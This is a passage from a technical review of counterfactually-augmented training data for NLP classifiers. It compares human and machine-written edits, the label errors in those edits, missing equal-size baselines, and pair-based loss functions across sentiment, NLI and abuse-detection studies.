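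Cost is another reason to train a smaller model. *CoCoGEC* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to correct grammar using machine-written counterfactuals, and the model matched or slightly beat prompted large models on deliberately altered test sentences. A fine-tuned model of that size is therefore a reasonable substitute for a larger prompted one. The result doesn't show how much the counterfactuals helped, because there was no comparison with training on the same amount of ordinary text.

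## Whether machine-written edits or paired training change the result

If CAD falls short because human edits are few, expensive and alike, it might help to generate edits with software, or to change the training so that a model learns more from each pair. Researchers have tried both, but most compared their method with training on the seeds alone or on the seeds plus someone else's edits. Without an equal-size baseline of ordinary examples, these studies can support only the add-on claim, however large their gains.

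### People against three programs

In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) did include that baseline. They trained RoBERTa to detect sexism and hate speech, always on the same number of posts. One training set contained only original posts, and the others mixed originals with edits. As in the group's 2021 study, edits made up half of each mixed set for hate speech and a quarter for sexism.

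The human edits came from earlier projects, and three programs wrote the rest. Polyjuice is a GPT-2 model trained to rewrite sentences in set ways, such as by negating them or deleting words. Flan-T5 is a small open model that follows instructions. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time.

The researchers tested on three out-of-domain datasets for sexism and four for hate speech, plus HateCheck, and averaged the results over five runs. Classifiers trained on human edits did worse in-domain than those trained on ordinary posts but better on nearly every out-of-domain set. ChatGPT's edits also beat ordinary posts and did nearly as well as human edits. Edits from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did poorly. Human edits alone worked best for hate speech, and a mixture of human and machine edits worked best for sexism.

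The main problem with the machine edits was that they often didn't change the correct label. Flan-T5 turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into a sentence saying men are less willing, which is still a generalization about the sexes. The researchers labeled it non-sexist in the training set anyway, because they assumed that every edit had worked. They made this assumption deliberately, since checking each edit would take the labor that automation is meant to save.

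Two of them later labeled 100 edits from each program for each task, without looking at the originals. Overall, 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits had the wrong label. The table gives the share of wrong labels for ChatGPT. It also gives the share for the other two programs and for each training set, both calculated from these figures.

| | Sexism | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
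| ChatGPT edits with the wrong label | 14% | 42% |
| Polyjuice and Flan-T5 edits with the wrong label | about 79% | 84% |
| Wrong labels in a training set with ChatGPT edits | about 4% | 21% |
| Wrong labels in a training set with Polyjuice or Flan-T5 edits | about 20% | 42% |

The classifiers' results follow these shares fairly well. Classifiers trained on ChatGPT's edits came closest to those trained on human edits on sexism, where few labels were wrong, and trailed further behind on hate speech.

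Part of the human advantage therefore comes from checking. The earlier projects had reviewed their human edits and thrown out the bad ones, while nobody reviewed the machine edits. Removing the failed machine edits before training would have shown whether people also write better edits. Newer models may fail less often than GPT-3.5, but they still fail. In the 2026 experiments by Wang and colleagues, few of the Swahili edits changed a classifier's prediction.

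The programs also changed the wrong amount of text. In the sexism data, people changed 2.4 words per post on average, Polyjuice 1.7 and ChatGPT 11.6. ChatGPT replaced "I do not like female engineering teachers" with a sentence expressing no preference between female and male ones. This edit changes the label but is close to writing a new post.

Sen and colleagues also estimated how easily a model could learn the label of each edit. ChatGPT's hate speech edits were easier to learn than the human ones, and the team suspects that edits this easy are not ambiguous enough to help out-of-domain. Hateful edits that added an identity term were also easy to learn, which suggests that the training data strengthened the association between such terms and hate speech that causes the false alarms on harmless posts.

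### Larger edits and retrieved edits

People told to change as little as possible tend to make the same few changes. *CORE* deals with this by giving the editor new wording. A model searches about 8 million sentences from film and Yelp reviews for ones that resemble the seed but express the opposite opinion. GPT-3 then edits the seed using the words of those sentences, the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave their workers, and four worked examples.

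Adding 1,700 machine-written edits to the full IMDb training set gave 78.1% accuracy on tweets and 90.8% on SST-2, compared with 75.8% and 88.2% for the same number of human edits. Human edits did better on edited IMDb reviews, with 88.5% accuracy against 86.4%.

Yet in a hand check of 100 of *CORE*'s sentiment edits, about 41% had the wrong label, roughly the rate at which ChatGPT failed on hate speech. *CORE*'s edits were only a small addition to 25,000 ordinary reviews, though, so wrong labels made up less than 3% of the training data, compared with 21% in the hate speech experiment. Bad edits seem to do less harm when they are added to a large ordinary dataset.

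*CORE* still depends on human editors, because its search model was trained on the 1,700 human edits. It also lacks an equal-size baseline from the same source as the seed examples, since its sentiment baseline used Amazon film reviews.

For NLI, the researchers added about 9,000 examples to MultiNLI, either *CORE* edits or new pairs from WaNLI, a dataset that crowd workers and GPT-3 built together. On HANS, accuracy was 72.6% with the edits and 70.9% with the new pairs. On SNLI, it was 84.3% with the edits and 84.9% with the new pairs. New pairs of good quality did about as well as edits, and Huang and colleagues found a similar tie for human edits.

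The method is also sensitive to the choice of search method. Replacing the trained search model with one that matches words lowered accuracy on HANS to 60.5%, about 8 points below accuracy with no added data.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, did not require edits to be minimal. Their program picks out the things a review sentence mentions, such as "film" or "source material", but not the opinion words. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned only on text of the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence that must contain those terms. One version also keeps the longest neutral opening of the original. Given a sentence by someone who couldn't wait to buy a game for the PS2, this version wrote one that begins the same way but ends "i can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox".

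The researchers added 2,203 edits from each source to 8,173 IMDb sentences and averaged the results over 30 runs. RoBERTa's average accuracy across tweets, Yelp and Amazon was 87.7% without edits, 88.9% with human edits and about 88.5% with the looser machine edits. Edits from two older programs that delete or swap opinion words gave 86.8% and 87.6%, so neither improved on training without edits.

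These gains are small, and the study has no equal-size baseline. The edits made the training set 27% larger, and adding as many ordinary sentences might have helped as much. On SST-2 the looser edits did better than the human ones, but the GPT-2 models had been tuned on the whole SST-2 collection, including its test sentences, which may have helped. In a hand check of 50 edits from the version that keeps the opening, only about half had changed the sentiment.

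One of their experiments does support pairing. When GPT-2 wrote text of the opposite sentiment without having to mention the same things as the seed, accuracy fell on every test set except ordinary IMDb reviews. Constrained edits that were closer to their seeds also did slightly better on tweets and Amazon reviews. However, the unconstrained text was more repetitive, which alone could explain its poor results.

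### Hand-labeling a tenth of the edits

If wrong labels are the main problem, people could check machine-written edits instead of writing their own. In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (Balashankar, Wang and colleagues, 2023), people labeled only 100 of every 1,000 edits that Polyjuice generated.

A second classifier learns from the 100 labeled edits. For each edit, it receives the seed, the seed's correct label, the edited text and the original classifier's predictions for both texts, and predicts the edit's label. This is easier than labeling the edit from scratch, because the second classifier only has to learn which kinds of change reverse a label, such as inserting "supposed to be" before "great". It then labels the other 900 edits, and the original classifier trains on all 1,000. In the full version of the method, Polyjuice also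 writes new edits of the kind the classifier is least sure about.

The table gives error rates in percent for a RoBERTa classifier trained on SST-2.

| How the edits got their labels | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits added | 9.2 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 15.2 |
| Seed's label, reversed only for negations | 11.3 | 15.9 | 21.5 | 15.4 |
| Original classifier's own prediction | 9.3 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 15.5 |
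| Second classifier | 7.2 | 13.1 | 17.2 | 13.6 |
| Second classifier, with edits chosen for uncertainty | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

Machine edits did not improve the classifier when their labels were guesses, but they helped a good deal when 100 human labels guided the labeling of the rest. On Amazon, the full method's error rate came close to the 11.7% of a classifier trained on 3,400 Amazon examples. This is the most encouraging result for machine-written edits, but it supports only the claim that adding edits to existing data helps. The edits were added to 4,000 SST-2 sentences, and nobody tested adding 1,000 more ordinary sentences instead.

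The experiments also suggest that automation doesn't solve the coverage problem. With all eight of Polyjuice's edit types in training, the classifier got 2.2% of negation edits wrong. It got 19.1% wrong with no edits in training and 11.2% wrong with every type except negation, so the other types helped with negation, but much less than when negation edits were included.

### Training on the pairs as pairs

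Ordinary training treats a seed and its edit as two unrelated examples, which discards the pairing that makes CAD different from other data. Several methods add information about the pairing to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. *PairCFR*, for instance, puts seeds and their edits in the same batch and adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together the model's representations of texts with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels.

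*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* proposes a method called ECF, whose loss has three parts:

*L* = *L*ₚ + *α* × *L*ₑ + *β* × *L*ₒ

*L*ₚ is the usual prediction loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. *L*ₑ and *L*ₒ are penalties, and *α* and *β* are their weights, both 0.1 for BERT and RoBERTa.

*L*ₑ treats the seeds and the edits as two separate sources. For each source, it measures the slope of the prediction loss as all of the model's output scores are multiplied by a number *w*, starting at *w* = 1. It then squares the two slopes and adds them. For example, if the model relies on "horror", which usually works on the seeds, scaling up its scores would reduce the loss there, with a slope of, say, −0.2. On the edits, relying on "horror" usually fails, and the slope is +0.2. The two slopes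 cancel in ordinary training on the combined data, but their squares don't, so *L*ₑ is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The model can reduce this penalty by relying less on "horror".

*L*ₒ is computed on one pair at a time. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, and its last layer uses only certain directions in that list to choose the label. The method splits each list into the part that affects the label and the part that doesn't, then penalizes the squared distance between the seed and the edit in the second part. If the lists were (2, 3) and (−2, 5) and only the first number affected the label, the penalty would be (3 − 5)² = 4, and the difference between 2 and −2 would not add to it. This pushes the model to represent the two texts alike in everything except the label.

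The table gives average out-of-domain accuracy in percent. The NLI figures are for MultiNLI, and the sentiment figures are for SST-2, Amazon and Yelp.

| Task and source of the edits | Model | Seeds only | Seeds and edits | Seeds and edits with ECF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI, human | BERT | 54.3 | 63.5 | 64.7 |
| NLI, human | RoBERTa | 67.9 | 71.0 | 72.7 |
| Sentiment, human | BERT | 85.4 | 88.4 | 90.1 |
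| Sentiment, human | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 91.6 | 93.0 |
| Sentiment, word-swapping program A | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| Sentiment, word-swapping program B | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 83.8 | 88.8 |

With human edits, ECF added between 1.2 and 1.7 points in these comparisons. The training data is the same in the last two columns, so the gain comes from the new loss. With machine edits, ECF added 5 or 6 points, but only because those edits had done so much harm. Even with ECF, RoBERTa did worse with machine edits than when trained on the seeds alone.

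The study does have an equal-size baseline of ordinary data, and human edits generally beat it even without ECF. Joshi and He found the reverse for RoBERTa on MultiNLI, where ordinary pairs scored 73.8% and CAD scored close to its result here. If their baseline also applies here, ECF's 72.7% recovers only most of the accuracy lost by using edits instead of ordinary pairs. ECF's gain of 1.7 points is also not much larger than the variation they measured between runs.

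ECF is meant to recover the robust features that editors leave unchanged, on the reasoning that the seeds still hold information about them. In the linear model of partial edits, combining the two kinds of classifier helps. The better classifier alone scores 76.0% on data from a new source, whether the edits cover a quarter or half of the robust evidence. The best weighted mixture scores 77.5% when the edits cover a quarter and 79.3% when they cover half.

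But *L*ₑ doesn't compute that mixture, and in this model it can't do what it is meant to do. In the example of the two children eating, the word "two" behaves in the edits just as "horror" does, so the penalty discourages the model from using either word, without distinguishing between them. ECF's gains in its experiments are real, but its theory doesn't explain them. They may come from a general steadying effect of the extra penalties on a small training set.

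### Work from 2025 and 2026

In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) combined edits written by a GPT model with a loss over three texts: the seed, its edit, and a copy of the seed with some unimportant words blanked out. They identified unimportant words by removing one part of speech at a time, such as articles, and checking whether accuracy fell. The loss is zero when the edit is further from the seed than the blanked copy is, by at least a set margin. This teaches the model to ignore the unimportant words and react to the words changed in the edit.

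The table gives average out-of-domain accuracy, in percent, for RoBERTa-large over three training runs. The test data are sentiment examples from four sources and the "hard" pairs of MultiNLI, which a classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets wrong.

| Training data | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 85.6 | 73.6 |
| Seeds and randomly altered copies | 90.4 | 71.0 |
| Seeds and human edits | 88.9 | 71.6 |
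| Seeds and GPT edits | 89.6 | 68.8 |
| Seeds, GPT edits and blanked copies, with the new loss | 92.2 | 74.5 |

The new loss gave the best result on both tasks. For NLI, it beat training on the seed examples alone by only 0.9 points, and with ordinary training the GPT edits lowered the score by almost 5 points. Human edits lowered it by 2 points on the pairs where breaking the model's reliance on shortcuts should help most.

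There is no equal-size baseline, but for sentiment the randomly altered copies come close to one. A simple program made one copy of each review by swapping, inserting or deleting a few words and kept the label, so the training set was as large as the one with human edits. Training on these copies beat training on the human edits by 1.5 points. Most of the gain from adding human edits to the seed reviews in this experiment could therefore have come from doubling the amount of text.

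In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) made edits by swapping sentences between existing reviews. They trained a model to pick the one sentence in a review that best explains its rating, then replaced that sentence with one picked from a review with the opposite rating. A new model trained on the resulting data picks better sentences, which make better edits, and the cycle repeats until the choices settle. In beer reviews rated for smell, the share of picked sentences that people had also marked as being about smell rose from 56.0% to 77.8% after one round and 93.6% at the end. In hotel reviews rated for cleanliness, the equivalent share barely changed, from 55.8% to 56.0%.

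The augmented training set was the same size as the original, so more data doesn't explain the improvement. But the improvement is in agreement with human judgment about which sentence matters, not in accuracy on data from a new source. The proof that the cycle converges also depends on the first model. If that model picks the wrong sentence too often, each round makes the next one worse, until the edits preserve the shortcut and remove the real evidence.

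Román Jaimes checked the edits more thoroughly in his December 2025 study. GPT-5-mini wrote them, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had to agree on an edit before it went into the data. He then fine-tuned a model already trained on SNLI, using 14,631 seeds, their edits, and an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs that changed with each pass through the data. He included the ordinary pairs to keep the model from forgetting its original task. He measured the gain on edited pairs against the model before this extra training, so it doesn't support the equal-size claim.

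*Macro*, from May 2026, trains the model that writes the edits instead of the classifier. A language model writes several edits of each text, and edits score higher if they change its prediction with few alterations. The model then learns to prefer its best edit to its worst. Compared with step-by-step prompting, this raised the share of successful edits by an average of 12.55% across four models and seven languages. But an edit counts as successful if it changes the model's own prediction, even if the correct label stays the same. Such an edit would carry a wrong label as training data, which may be one reason why training on *Macro*'s edits raised accuracy by less than a point and training on a rival method's edits lowered it.

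The table sorts the studies by whether they compared edits with the same number of ordinary examples.

| Study | What is new | Equal-size baseline | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen and colleagues (2023) | Edits by three programs | Yes | Human edits best or in the best mix, ChatGPT close behind |
| *PairCFR* (2024) | Contrastive loss over pairs | Yes | Better out-of-domain than ordinary training on the same pairs |
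| *Unlock the Potential* (2023) | Two penalties over pairs | Yes | 1 to 2 points for BERT and RoBERTa with human edits |
| Kehelella and Dutta (2026) | GPT-4o-mini edits of passages | Yes | About 1 point out-of-domain |
| Plyler and Chi (2025) | Repeated sentence swaps | Yes, but no test in a new source | Better agreement with human judgment |
| *CORE* (2022) | Retrieved wording | Partly, from other sources | Ahead on sentiment, level on NLI |
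| Howard and colleagues (2022) | Larger edits | No | Under 1 point over no edits |
| Balashankar and colleagues (2023) | A tenth labeled by hand | No | Large gains over no edits |
| Bae and colleagues (2025) | Loss over three texts | No | Large gain on sentiment, 0.9 points on NLI |
| Román Jaimes (2025) | Panel of model judges | No | Gain on pairs from the same process |
| *Macro* (2026) | Training the editor | No | Under 1 point in-domain |

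The largest gains, apart from Plyler and Chi's, come from studies without a baseline trained on the same amount of ordinary data. In studies that included this baseline, machine edits beat ordinary data in abuse detection and, narrowly, in question answering. For NLI, the most disputed task, none of these studies compares machine edits with the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs.

### When the editor has to guess

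Better software might fix the wrong labels, but Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, describe a problem that fluent edits don't solve. To write what a text would have been under other circumstances, an editor has to know the context in which it was written, and the text often doesn't show this. They analyze an editor that always assumes the most likely context, and prove that training on its edits may not make a classifier ignore the context. They also describe a language task where the resulting classifier isn't robust.

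Suppose, for example, that a program rewrites medical notes to remove signs of which ward they came from. Of the notes with a certain abbreviation, 80% come from ward A and 20% from ward B. The program treats them all as ward A notes and removes only ward A's phrasing. Ward B's phrasing stays in the other 20%, and a classifier can still learn to link it to a diagnosis. In a hospital where most notes with the abbreviation come from ward B, that shortcut would affect most of them.

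The argument applies to human editors as well as programs, since neither can see the context, but it applies less directly to CAD. An editor who turns a negative horror review into a positive one leaves the genre alone, and so doesn't need to identify it or work out how it shaped the wording. The editor does have to guess what the reviewer would have written after enjoying the film, and can guess wrong.

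People guess differently, since two workers who edited the same IMDb review mostly changed different parts of it. A language model on a low randomness setting, such as the one Bae and colleagues used, tends to make the most probable edit every time, which is much closer to the editor in the proof. Asking several people, or sampling several different edits from a model, would make the guesses more varied but each seed more expensive.
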